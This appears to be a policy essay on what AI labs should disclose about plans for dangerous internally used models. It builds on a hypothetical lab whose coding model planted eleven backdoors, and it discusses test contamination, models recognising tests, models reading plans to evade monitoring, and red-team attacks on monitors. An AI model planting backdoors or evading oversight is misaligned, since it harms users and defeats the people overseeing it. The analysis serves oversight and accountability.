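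The third premise needs more defence. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) says that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk of harm by others, but that attempts to spell it out run into notorious puzzles. Robert Nozick raised one in 1974 when he asked how small a risk of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. Everyone who drives through a town slightly raises the residents' chance of dying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that if driving required every resident's consent, any one of them could keep all the others off the roads.

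The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson answers that we have a right not to have others expose us to risk, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of exchange that works to our advantage. For example, I accept the risk from your driving because you accept the risk from mine. The patients have no such exchange with Larkfield, since they don't expose the company to any comparable risk. Larkfield could argue that the bargain is fair because the patients may gain from free software, but they can't judge this without knowing what Larkfield does when it finds that a model is dangerous. Larkfield can't get everyone's consent, but it can give everyone reasons in one published document. So the patients have no right to veto the model, but they have a decent claim to see Larkfield's plan for dangerous models.

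Larkfield owes outsiders an explanation if its model could endanger them, just as someone who keeps a tank of chlorine owes one to the neighbours. Larkfield could reply that it owns the model, its engineers agreed to use it and no law forbids this. That is a good answer to most questions about a company, such as why it trained a coding model instead of one that draws, but a poor answer to questions about a danger to the public.

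The law may also require more than Larkfield thinks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the most capable models call for wider duties of care. It also points out that courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely what is common, so Larkfield could not defend itself just by showing that other labs do the same. Negligence law therefore shows that ownership doesn't settle the matter. But a company can be careful without telling anyone, so the case for publishing the plan still has to rest on what Larkfield owes the people it puts at risk.

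### Power that nobody granted

Even if the risk to patients turned out to be tiny, Larkfield's chief executive would have decided for thousands of people who never asked her to.

The familiar principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it is more plausible when the decision could seriously harm them. Applied to every decision, it would give almost everyone a say in almost everything, including Larkfield's prices. Even when serious harm is possible, a say need not be a vote. Larkfield could, for example, invite comments on a draft of its plan, which would mean letting people read the draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI zero for consultation because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

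*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Lazar thinks such power is in tension with freedom and equality even when its holder means well. To be acceptable, it must serve a good purpose, follow clear rules that people know in advance, and belong to someone with a right to use it. If the powerful act in secret, people can't check whether they are following the rules or have a right to their power. He concludes that those with serious power must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they meet these conditions.

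Lazar's argument applies to Larkfield only in part. His demanding standards apply when the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, which he defines as setting and enforcing an institution's rules. Larkfield governs nobody outside the company when it lets its engineers carry on. A lab comes closer to governing when it decides what its models will refuse to do for millions of users, or who may use a model that finds security holes, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Lazar also holds that all power over others needs some justification, so a weaker version of his demand applies to Larkfield.

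Other writers ask more of private companies. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can recognise it as rightful, and it applies this standard to private companies with public-facing power. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public help write the principles that guide companies' models. It presents this as a thought experiment that depends partly on the unproven premise that AI will dramatically change who holds power.

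Most patients would prefer an effective medicine to a less effective one that doctors can explain, so someone might object that results matter more than explanations. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual, because trials can measure whether a drug works and doctors generally want what their patients want. No trial has tested Larkfield's decisions, and a company with a launch date has somewhat different incentives from a hospital.

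Lay people can judge some parts of a technical plan, though some people object that they can't and that there is no point in showing them one. Anyone can understand a sentence about whether the engineers must stop, who decides and how soon. Other parts are harder. Few readers could say whether 1,000 simulated jobs are enough to catch a model that plants a backdoor once in 5,000 jobs. (They aren't, because the test would miss it about four times in five.) Lazar requires citizens to understand only enough to tell whether the company is using its power properly, not every detail. For the harder parts, they can turn to independent experts and journalists, who also need to see the plan before they can explain it.

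### Rules that work only in secret

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political conduct. Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. In Kant's examples, a rule fails because announcing it would defeat its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) examines the test in detail.

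Suppose Larkfield's managers have an unwritten rule to call every backdoor a bug until launch day. If customers learned of it, they would stop believing the company's reports and the rule would stop working. The rule fails Kant's test, and it also seems plainly wrong. A rule to suspend internal use within a day would work just as well if it were public.

The test works less well in other cases. A police raid on the local mafia would fail if the police announced the date, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The police can still announce the broader rule that they sometimes raid without warning. Kant didn't say how broadly to state a rule, so Larkfield can't use his test to decide how much detail to publish. For instance, Larkfield could announce that it makes surprise checks on how engineers use the model, but keep the dates secret.

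The powerful can also pass the test too easily. Kant accepted that a ruler whom nobody can resist has no need to hide his intentions. If hospitals had no alternative to Larkfield's program, the company would lose nothing by declaring that it never suspends a model just before a launch.

The philosopher David Luban suggests fixing this by counting a rule's failure in public against it only when people would have good moral grounds for resisting the rule. Hospitals that dropped Larkfield for disguising backdoors would have such grounds. If they left only because a rival's plan was shorter and easier to read, Larkfield's plan would be unpopular but not unjust.

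Kant's test is hypothetical, so a rule can pass it without being published. Larkfield could say that its plan would survive publication and then never publish it. But people who write a plan that nobody else will read have little reason to check whether it would survive. Luban thinks the best way to get officials to write policies that could withstand publicity is to make actual publicity more likely.

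The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that even this opinion should be kept comparatively secret. An executive at Larkfield might likewise reason that the risk is small, the model is useful and publicity would only cause panic. Luban answers that the public's ignorance doesn't justify secrecy unless the people in charge also know better. Larkfield's executives surely know better how their model works, but companies don't choose executives for their judgement about how much risk a hospital's patients should bear.

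Philosophers still disagree about Sidgwick's view. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended it, and Brad Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that moral rules must be suitable for teaching openly and for justifying one's behaviour to others.

John Rawls set a higher standard for the principles of justice that govern a whole society. People should be able to tell what the principles demand of them, using information available to them, and to see whether others comply. Larkfield's plan is a much smaller matter, but the standard is useful for judging it. A promise of "appropriate action" fails because people can't tell what it requires. A promise to suspend internal use is clear about that, but it still fails because outsiders can't see whether the engineers have stopped.

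G. A. Cohen objected that good faith is sometimes enough. A couple can share the housework fairly without a public standard for how bad someone's back must be to excuse them from washing up. One answer is that when people have to make large sacrifices, they need more assurance that others will do their part. A lab that shelves its best model for six months gives up a great deal, and it will want to know that its rivals would do the same.

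### Time to prepare

A hospital that learns of a possible backdoor can go back to last month's version of the program, search its records for intruders or disconnect the program. It won't know to do any of this if Larkfield keeps quiet. Larkfield has the information, would lose little by sharing it compared with what the hospital may lose, and may be the only one able to give the warning. If people in that position have a duty to warn, Larkfield has one.

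This argument supports telling the people who can act, and some of them may need to know before others. Bommasani and colleagues advise giving advance notice of a specific flaw to those who can repair it, since a public list of backdoors would also help thieves. More general news is useful to more people. News that models can write backdoors that get past reviewers, for example, would give everyone who accepts code from strangers a reason to check it more carefully. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argues that companies should disclose new capabilities sooner after noticing them, so that the public has longer to prepare.

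The response plan helps defenders too. A hospital that has read it knows whether to expect a call from Larkfield within a day. If Larkfield doesn't commit to any warning in the plan, the hospital can choose another program.

American law already gives people this kind of information about chemicals. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act requires sites that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals to notify state and local officials. A local committee, whose members include firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and the companies, then writes an emergency plan. The plan covers what the site's operators will do after a leak, who will make decisions, how the public will be told and how people will evacuate.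 Anyone can read the plan, except for some confidential details.

The Act would suit Larkfield's case in two ways. A company's duties depend on what it keeps on site, whether or not it sells any, so a similar law for AI could cover a model that only engineers use. People can also read the plan before anything leaks. The comparison is weaker on who counts as living nearby. Chemists can measure what is in a tank and estimate which streets a leak would reach, but nobody can make a similar estimate of whom a backdoor would affect. Larkfield therefore has no obvious neighbours who could form a local committee to write its plan.

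Under the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty that mostly European countries adopted in 1998, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, whatever their nationality or country of residence. The public can also take part in certain decisions early, while all the options are still open. When a threat is imminent, authorities must immediately give the people at risk any information they hold that could help prevent or limit the harm.

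The convention has exceptions too, and it mainly binds public authorities. Under a similar treaty for AI, a Danish hospital could ask its government what it knew about Larkfield's model but could not question Larkfield. California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, exempt labs' incident reports from public records requests.

### A plan made before the pressure starts

Larkfield gives up almost nothing by adopting a strict plan before it has a dangerous model. Once it has such a model, with a launch date set and rivals close behind, every small exception will look reasonable. If only people inside the company have seen the plan, the chief executive can tell herself it was a draft. That is harder to do once outsiders have read it.

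The political theorist Jon Elster argues that politicians who defend a principle in public may stick to it after it stops suiting them, to avoid looking opportunistic, and may even come to believe it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reviews evidence on the other side. James Madison thought secrecy had helped the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787, because members who had committed themselves publicly would have felt bound to keep their positions. Daniel Naurin found signs that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed more to self-interest in public than in private, the opposite of what Elster would predict. Elster himself recommended writing constitutions through private committee discussions followed by public debate. Larkfield could do something similar by letting its staff argue freely over drafts and then publishing and defending the result.

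Companies can also say one thing in private and another in public. Bommasani and colleagues describe how researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. They say they are not suggesting AI companies have the same motives. A published plan would make such a gap easier to spot, because Larkfield's staff could compare it with what their managers tell them to do.

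This is a good reason for Larkfield to publish its plan, but it doesn't give any particular person a right to see it. A regulator with a copy might apply the same pressure. Publication also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to its plan, since Anthropic dropped its public promise to pause.

### Is it enough to tell the government?

Larkfield might offer to show everything to the government and nothing to anyone else. Voters elect governments partly to deal with dangers they can't assess themselves. Officials can hire experts, keep secrets and give orders, so on this view the public is already represented.

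This is the best objection to a public right to know, and it succeeds for some information, such as the exact details of the eleven backdoors, which officials could use but most voters could not. It fails for the response plan, because voters also have to judge how well the government handles the labs, and they can't do that if the plan and the government's opinion of it are both secret. Lazar compares authority to consent. People who don't know what they are agreeing to have barely agreed, and they can't sensibly withdraw their permission without knowing how it is being used.

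Governments also miss some of a technology's harms. Bommasani and colleagues write that citizens, journalists, academics and campaigners are often the first to identify them, especially when officials are short of resources. They conclude that policy should often favour public disclosure.

It also matters which government Larkfield tells. Hospitals in Brazil may run its appointments program, and their patients have no vote in California or Washington. Opponents of disclosure may also argue from the same fact that if the people affected live all over the world, "the public" is too vague a group for anyone to owe it anything.

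But Larkfield can put a document on its website without first deciding who belongs to the public, and someone in São Paulo can read it as easily as someone in San Francisco. The vagueness of "the public" is a bigger problem for things only some people can have, such as committee seats. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that voters should answer to one another and to people without a vote, who then included all women. By the same reasoning, Brazilian patients can ask Larkfield for its reasons even though they have no say in Californian law.

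### What each group can claim

| Group | What it can claim in advance | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy the model | The plan before they sign, and serious findings about the model they use | They can't accept a risk they don't know about |
| Operators of software the model may have altered | A fast, specific warning | They need time to prepare and never accepted the risk |
| Governments | The full plan and serious findings | They have to prepare, and they act for people who can't see secret material |
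| People in other countries | The published plan and the same warnings as anyone else at risk | Larkfield exposes them to the same danger |
| Citizens in general | The plan, who decides under it, and any changes | Power over others needs public reasons, and rules that work only in secret are suspect |

Customers depend least on moral arguments for being told in advance, because a large customer can require disclosure in its contract. A small company probably has to accept Larkfield's standard terms, so a published plan helps it more.

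The operators' claim is the most urgent and the hardest to meet. Larkfield gives its appointments program away, so it may not know which hospitals have installed it. Larkfield can contact the hospitals it knows of, but it may be able to reach the rest only by telling the public about the finding, even though only the operators have a strong claim to know in advance.

### What Americans tell pollsters

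Moral claims don't depend on majority support. Bommasani and colleagues recall a 1984 *Washington Post* poll in which 65 per cent of Americans opposed compulsory seat belt laws. Those laws now seem ordinary. But politicians deciding whether to turn a claim into law will want to know what voters think.

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026 and found that 73 per cent worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing AI development was a good thing, while 13 per cent thought it was a bad thing. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers an October poll by AP-NORC, in which eight in ten people wanted AI kept under human control and few had much confidence in either major political party to manage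 it.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which a vast majority wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety benchmarks. El Balad's Arabic-language report on the poll puts that majority at 86 per cent and adds that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

None of these answers was to a question about whether a lab should have to say in advance what it would do with a dangerous model, so they don't show that people want to see response plans. Someone who favours independent benchmarks may want experts to check the labs so that she doesn't have to, and someone who distrusts the companies' leaders may not believe any plan they publish.

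## What should be public, and what should only officials or auditors see?

Larkfield could publish its response plan, warn the hospitals that run its appointments program, and show the full record of the eleven backdoors only to officials and an auditor. In December 2026, two real labs took a similar approach to sharing what they knew about a dangerous discovery.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

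While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by scrambling private messages and confirming that websites are genuine. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. In a joint statement on 5 December, they told the public that the weaknesses existed but were not an immediate threat, and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers did not share them. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

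The public could be fairly sure that the weaknesses were real. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who called the discovery new and valid. His agency had heard about it from American officials through classified channels, so he may have been passing on their judgement.

People could also tell what to do. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Outsiders can check part of that promise, because anyone who connects to a website can see which methods it accepts.

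The names of the algorithms became partly public. The NSA had published a list of algorithms to remove, and Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that some of them are widely used to secure websites. Within two days, several cryptographers were pointing to one called P-256, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. A little over half of the website certificates from the previous month contained a P-256 key. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* that its browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Mozilla also began moving away from P-256, although it said it had no inside information. Neither the labs nor the NSA had confirmed the guess, but officials can hardly tell people what to replace without hinting at what is weak. The attack methods, which an attacker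 would need most, remained secret.

Outsiders could not tell how serious the weaknesses were. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA described the discoveries, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat". A joint statement issued the same day by ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three federal bodies that deal with cybersecurity, found no "immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions could be accurate if only a rich state could exploit the weaknesses. Mozilla's cryptographers, quoted in the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), similarly guessed that well-equipped states might pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets, but a hospital could not tell from these statements whether it was one of them.

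The public was least able to judge how the labs had behaved. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses promptly, but nobody can check this without the dates. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which names no sources, reports that the labs and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. The administration asked the labs to pause this line of work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI did not say who had decided what to do, or whether the findings crossed a threshold in either company's safety framework.

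Publishing the month of a discovery could help critics considerably while giving attackers little they could use. The companies may have worried that exact dates would reveal which model was responsible. If so, they could have shown the dates to an auditor, who could have told the public whether "promptly" was a fair description.

Anthropic had been more open about attacks that didn't affect systems in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a common cipher. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. Outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026)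 explains.

In November, Anthropic took a middle course with a theoretical attack on the newer standards, showing drafts to the government and outside cryptographers before publishing the papers. The cryptographers had just formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose such findings. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, they concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no such review in their December statement.

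### What attackers and thieves could use

If Larkfield published the exact location of a backdoor in its appointments program, thieves could use it before some hospitals had installed a corrected version. Larkfield should repair the program before publishing the location, as software developers routinely do. Coin Insider reports that an AI scan in October 2026 found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software, and that the developers released a fix before they told the public.

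This justifies a delay until people have had time to install the fix. Weaknesses in an algorithm's mathematics are harder to handle, because replacing an algorithm everywhere takes years. Britain's timetable gives even its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The details may not stay secret that long, since two labs have already found such weaknesses separately.

The argument hardly applies to the response plan. A thief learns nothing useful from a promise to suspend internal use within a day.

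An early announcement could also draw thieves to the model. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work on encryption. Larkfield could reasonably spend a few days tightening its security before announcing that its model writes backdoors that reviewers miss. Waiting months would be hard to justify, because the spies most able to steal a model are probably watching the leading labs already. Larkfield would also have no good reason to keep the news from officials who could help protect the model.

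### Would the public panic?

The encryption warnings did cause alarm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. One US official reassured people that they didn't have to hoard food.

But the speculation began before the official warning. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the labs were almost certainly withholding major cryptographic discoveries, and rumours spread for a week before the NSA published anything. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had argued on 20 November that uncertainty is itself harmful because it can lead people to abandon sound methods. He wanted labs to publish their failed attacks too, so that researchers could see which methods had withstood them.

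We can't know whether fuller disclosure would have gone better that week, and naming a weak algorithm before anyone had a replacement ready might have caused more alarm. But the episode shows that keeping quiet doesn't reliably keep people calm. It also shows the harm in officials saying both "significant threat" and "no immediate threat" without explaining how both can be true. If Larkfield warns the hospitals, it should tell them which versions of the program to worry about and what to do that day.

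A lab also needs time to check whether its discovery is real, because people would soon stop listening to a lab that announced every unchecked result. Claude took about a week to develop the July attack on the weakened cipher, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Tests that everyone has seen

Larkfield found its backdoors by giving the model 1,000 programming jobs. If it published all 1,000, they could end up in the text used to train its next model. That model might then do well only because it had seen the jobs before or recognized that it was being tested, so finding no backdoors would mean very little.

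Larkfield can still publish how many jobs it used, what kind they were, what it counted as a backdoor, and the result. It can publish the jobs themselves once it stops using them. Until then, an auditor should see everything, because a model can easily pass a test that is too simple.

Larkfield could also publish a hash of the test file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone changed the file, its hash would no longer match the published one, so Larkfield could later prove that it hadn't swapped hard tests for easy ones.

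Larkfield would have to add random characters to the file before computing the code, so that nobody could confirm a guess about the contents. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he knew of Anthropic's November paper, posted a hash of its title without adding random characters, and somebody had worked out the title by the next morning.

### Rivals, embarrassment and vaguer promises

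*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a machine-learning workshop paper, gives the fullest account of what rivals could learn from labs' disclosures. If a lab reports how much of its computing power goes to internal models, competitors can infer its research strategy and might respond by automating their own research faster. The paper recommends giving regulators exact figures and the public rounded ones, or publishing some facts after a short delay.

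Again, this is a better argument for keeping some of the evidence private than for hiding the plan. If a rival copied Larkfield's rule about suspending dangerous models, Larkfield would lose nothing and everyone else would be a little safer.

Labs may also want to hide practices that would look bad. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't fully remove this motive, because a regulator who reads a private report may still find the company's practices inadequate. The motive shouldn't count against disclosure, because Larkfield's legitimate interest in protecting its training methods doesn't extend to hiding that nobody checked the engineers' code.

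Companies may respond to disclosure by promising less. It is easier to prove that a company broke an exact promise, so Larkfield's lawyers will suggest writing "promptly" instead of "within a day". Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, worry that a company might examine itself less closely if it had to publish what it found. They also worry that a lab could point to a competitor's weaker practices to excuse its own.

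Keeping the plan confidential wouldn't make it less vague, because Larkfield would have the same reason to write "promptly" if a regulator could enforce it. With a public plan, customers and journalists can at least see that a rival promised 24 hours and Larkfield didn't. The worry about self-examination is more serious, and it supports letting an auditor, but not the public, see candid internal reviews, so that staff can write down bad news without worrying about how it will look to the public.

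### When a model reads the plan

Labs train models on public text, which could include the labs' own plans. A model with goals its developer did not intend might use those plans to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues include this among the risks of describing safeguards in detail.

Larkfield should therefore keep the workings of its monitoring out of public documents, but it can be much more open about what it will do after it detects a problem. A model could probably guess without reading the plan that it would lose access for planting backdoors, so publishing that consequence would probably give it little extra reason to hide them. Employers publish similar rules, even though knowing that thieves get fired gives an employee a reason to hide a theft. Larkfield could also try to leave the plan out of its models' training data, although it would struggle to remove every article that quoted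 the plan.

### Who should see each item

Charnock and colleagues recommend a general public report and more detailed private reports for regulators and trusted outsiders, but for now they let labs decide which details go in which report. The table suggests how to divide Larkfield's whole response plan and the evidence behind it. A vetted auditor here means an outside expert who has agreed to protect confidential material and has no financial stake in the company.

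| Item | Public | Government | Vetted auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Full text | Full text | Full text and the reasoning behind it |
| Decision-makers | Job titles and powers | Names and emergency contacts | Records of each decision |
| Default action | Full text, with time limits | Immediate notice when the company takes it | Logs that show whether it happened |
| Test results | Main figures and their limits | Full results at once | Full results and original records |
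| Test contents | Number and type; old tests after retirement | Samples, or all of them if officials run tests | Everything |
| Safeguards | General types and how well they worked | Details and known weaknesses | Details, with permission to try to defeat them |
| Security measures | The standard the company aims for and whether an outsider confirmed it | Details, for agencies that defend against spies | Details, without taking copies away |
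| Extent of internal use | Types of work, approximate number of users, share of code that people review | Exact figures | Usage records |
| Dissenting advice | The substance and the company's answer, without names | Full advice about serious risks | Original advice and interviews |

Larkfield should publish its thresholds, its decision-makers' roles and its default action, because outsiders need them to tell whether it kept its word, and attackers and rivals could do little with them. Charnock and colleagues include a lab's planned responses to worrying behaviour among the four disclosures they would ask for first, because they expect significant benefits with little burden or risk. Officials need the decision-makers' names in advance in case they have to reach someone at night, but the public doesn't.

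The main test results should be public too. Customers can learn a lot from a figure such as "eleven backdoors in 1,000 routine jobs", and publishing it would hardly help a thief. OpenAI published a comparable figure for Astra's attacks in AISI's exercise, so a lab can release results like these while selling the model. Officials should get the full results sooner, because they may have to warn other companies.

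Charnock and colleagues distinguish safeguards that shape a model's general behaviour from systems that catch particular violations. A lab can usually describe the first kind safely, but details of the second could reveal weak points. Those weak points may remain if nobody outside the lab examines the systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers have also found flaws in safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI let them examine, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards.

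Descriptions of security measures should go to the fewest people, because each extra copy is another that could be stolen. Even within government, an office that checks whether reports arrive on time doesn't need a map of Larkfield's network.

Dissenting advice, which isn't on Charnock and colleagues' list, is the hardest item to classify as public or restricted. If Larkfield's safety team advised stopping and the chief executive let the engineers carry on, outsiders would want to know that more than almost anything else. But staff who expected their memos to be published might write blander ones. Publishing the substance of the disagreement without names is a reasonable compromise if an auditor can compare the published version with the original, though colleagues in a small team may still guess who dissented.

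### Models that only staff use

Customers can test a model once it is on sale, but while only Larkfield's engineers have access to it, outsiders have to rely on what Larkfield tells them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that very little is publicly known about internal deployments.

Labs have published a few details about how they use their models internally. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of the model's development and reported becoming about four times as productive on average. OpenAI wrote that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later versions of Codex. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview dates the internal release of an early version to 24 February 2026, more than a month before chosen partners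 got the model. Outsiders can't work out from one such date how long the gap between internal use and release usually is.

Labs may never release some models. Anthropic had no plan to sell Model 2 when Axios reported on it in August. Stix and colleagues expect labs to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, perhaps for as long as those systems are in use. A lab whose model speeds up its own research has a reason not to share that model with competitors. If labs publish reports only when they release a model, the public might never see reports on the most important ones.

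Stix and colleagues propose a system card, written before internal use begins and shared with the relevant government agencies and with staff who have clearance. They also suggest two bodies inside the company, a board to oversee decisions about internal use and a team to monitor it. A government might offer a lab energy or better security in return for openness. The card would have helped Larkfield, since somebody would have had to write down what was known about the model before 300 engineers started using it. But the public would not see the card, and both bodies would belong to the company.

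Charnock and colleagues would also give the public a regular report, separate from any product release. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside a lab, such as research, training or safety testing, even if customers can use it too, while Stix and colleagues cover only models that outsiders can't use. The broader definition is better for Larkfield's case because the engineers' access to company systems would be just as risky after the model went on sale.

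The other three disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would ask for first are:

- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of changes to the software for training new models a human expert reviews, and how

The share of changes that people review matters most for backdoors. If people review nearly every change, Larkfield has some chance of catching a backdoor before it affects the next model. If they review only one in fifty, readers will know to worry that a backdoor could get through.

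Under this proposal, a lab would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Larkfield would have had to report when its 300 engineers started work, but not when it found the backdoors three weeks later, because that was not a change in use. If Larkfield waited for the next regular report, the public would hear about the backdoors more than two months after it found them. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a proposal to update the report whenever something undermines the company's published argument that a model is safe. Larkfield would then have to report the backdoors at once, if it had published such an argument.

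They considered asking how long each internal deployment had lasted, but gave the question a lower priority than it deserves. Once a model is on sale, competitors would learn little from the date when staff started using it, and outsiders could calculate the gap between internal use and release for every model, as they can for Mythos Preview. For models that never go on sale, the regular report could give the month when staff started using them.

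American officials may already see more than the public realises. The state laws require confidential summaries of internal risks, and VandeHei describes something like a secret regulatory regime, in which the NSA examines unreleased models and sometimes delays them. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei calls the government's handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive. That may be right, but voters can't judge a policy they don't know exists. The government could publish how many models it has examined and how many it has restricted without revealing anything that would help a thief.

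Even a detailed report on internal use could be wrong. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check them. They think labs have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against the lab. But someone would first have to discover that the record was false, and if Larkfield's model never left the company, Larkfield's employees would be best placed to do that.

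## How can outsiders check what a lab says?

Suppose Larkfield publishes three statements about its coding model: the model planted eleven backdoors in 1,000 test jobs, the company's monitors would catch any further backdoors, and the engineers lost access within a day. An outsider could check the first by testing the model and the second by trying to get backdoors past the monitors. Checking the third would require seeing the company's records or talking to its staff. Labs have been more willing to let outsiders test their models than to let them examine how the labs make decisions.

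### Testing before release

An evaluator could write 1,000 programming jobs that Larkfield had never seen, give them to the model and count the backdoors. If the evaluator found thirty, the difference from eleven would probably not be due to chance, and Larkfield would have to explain it.

Outsiders can test safeguards in much the same way. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October 2026.

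It is harder to say what a test result means for real work. Alex Mallen of Redwood says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

Pre-release tests also miss models that a lab doesn't plan to release. METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. About two weeks later, Sol was one of two models involved in the Hugging Face incident. The other model, which led the effort, was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally.

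### Auditing the company

An auditor can check whether the company did what it promised. At Larkfield, the auditor would compare the promise to suspend internal use within a day with the log of when the engineers lost access. The auditor can do this without settling any hard scientific question, but needs to know that the log is genuine and that no other group of engineers kept access to the model.

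How much an auditor can rule out depends on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. Some of its 48 authors are from organisations that would do the auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
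| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents; some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; models nobody mentioned; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
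| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision; training data; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

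A level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. If Larkfield offered its older model for inspection and never mentioned the newer one its engineers were using, the auditor could write a favourable report that contained no false statements. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". A level 2 auditor would probably learn of the newer model from the computing records or from an engineer, unless Larkfield tried to hide it.

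The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2, soon, for the leading ones. In January 2026 its authors thought level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, level 2 would become practical by mid-year, and level 3 might be possible in early 2027 if companies and others invested quickly. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. When a lab announces an outside audit, readers should ask which level the auditor reached, and assume a low one if they get no answer.

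Audits also go out of date. An auditor could confirm on Monday that Larkfield's engineers had lost access, and the company could restore it on Thursday. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

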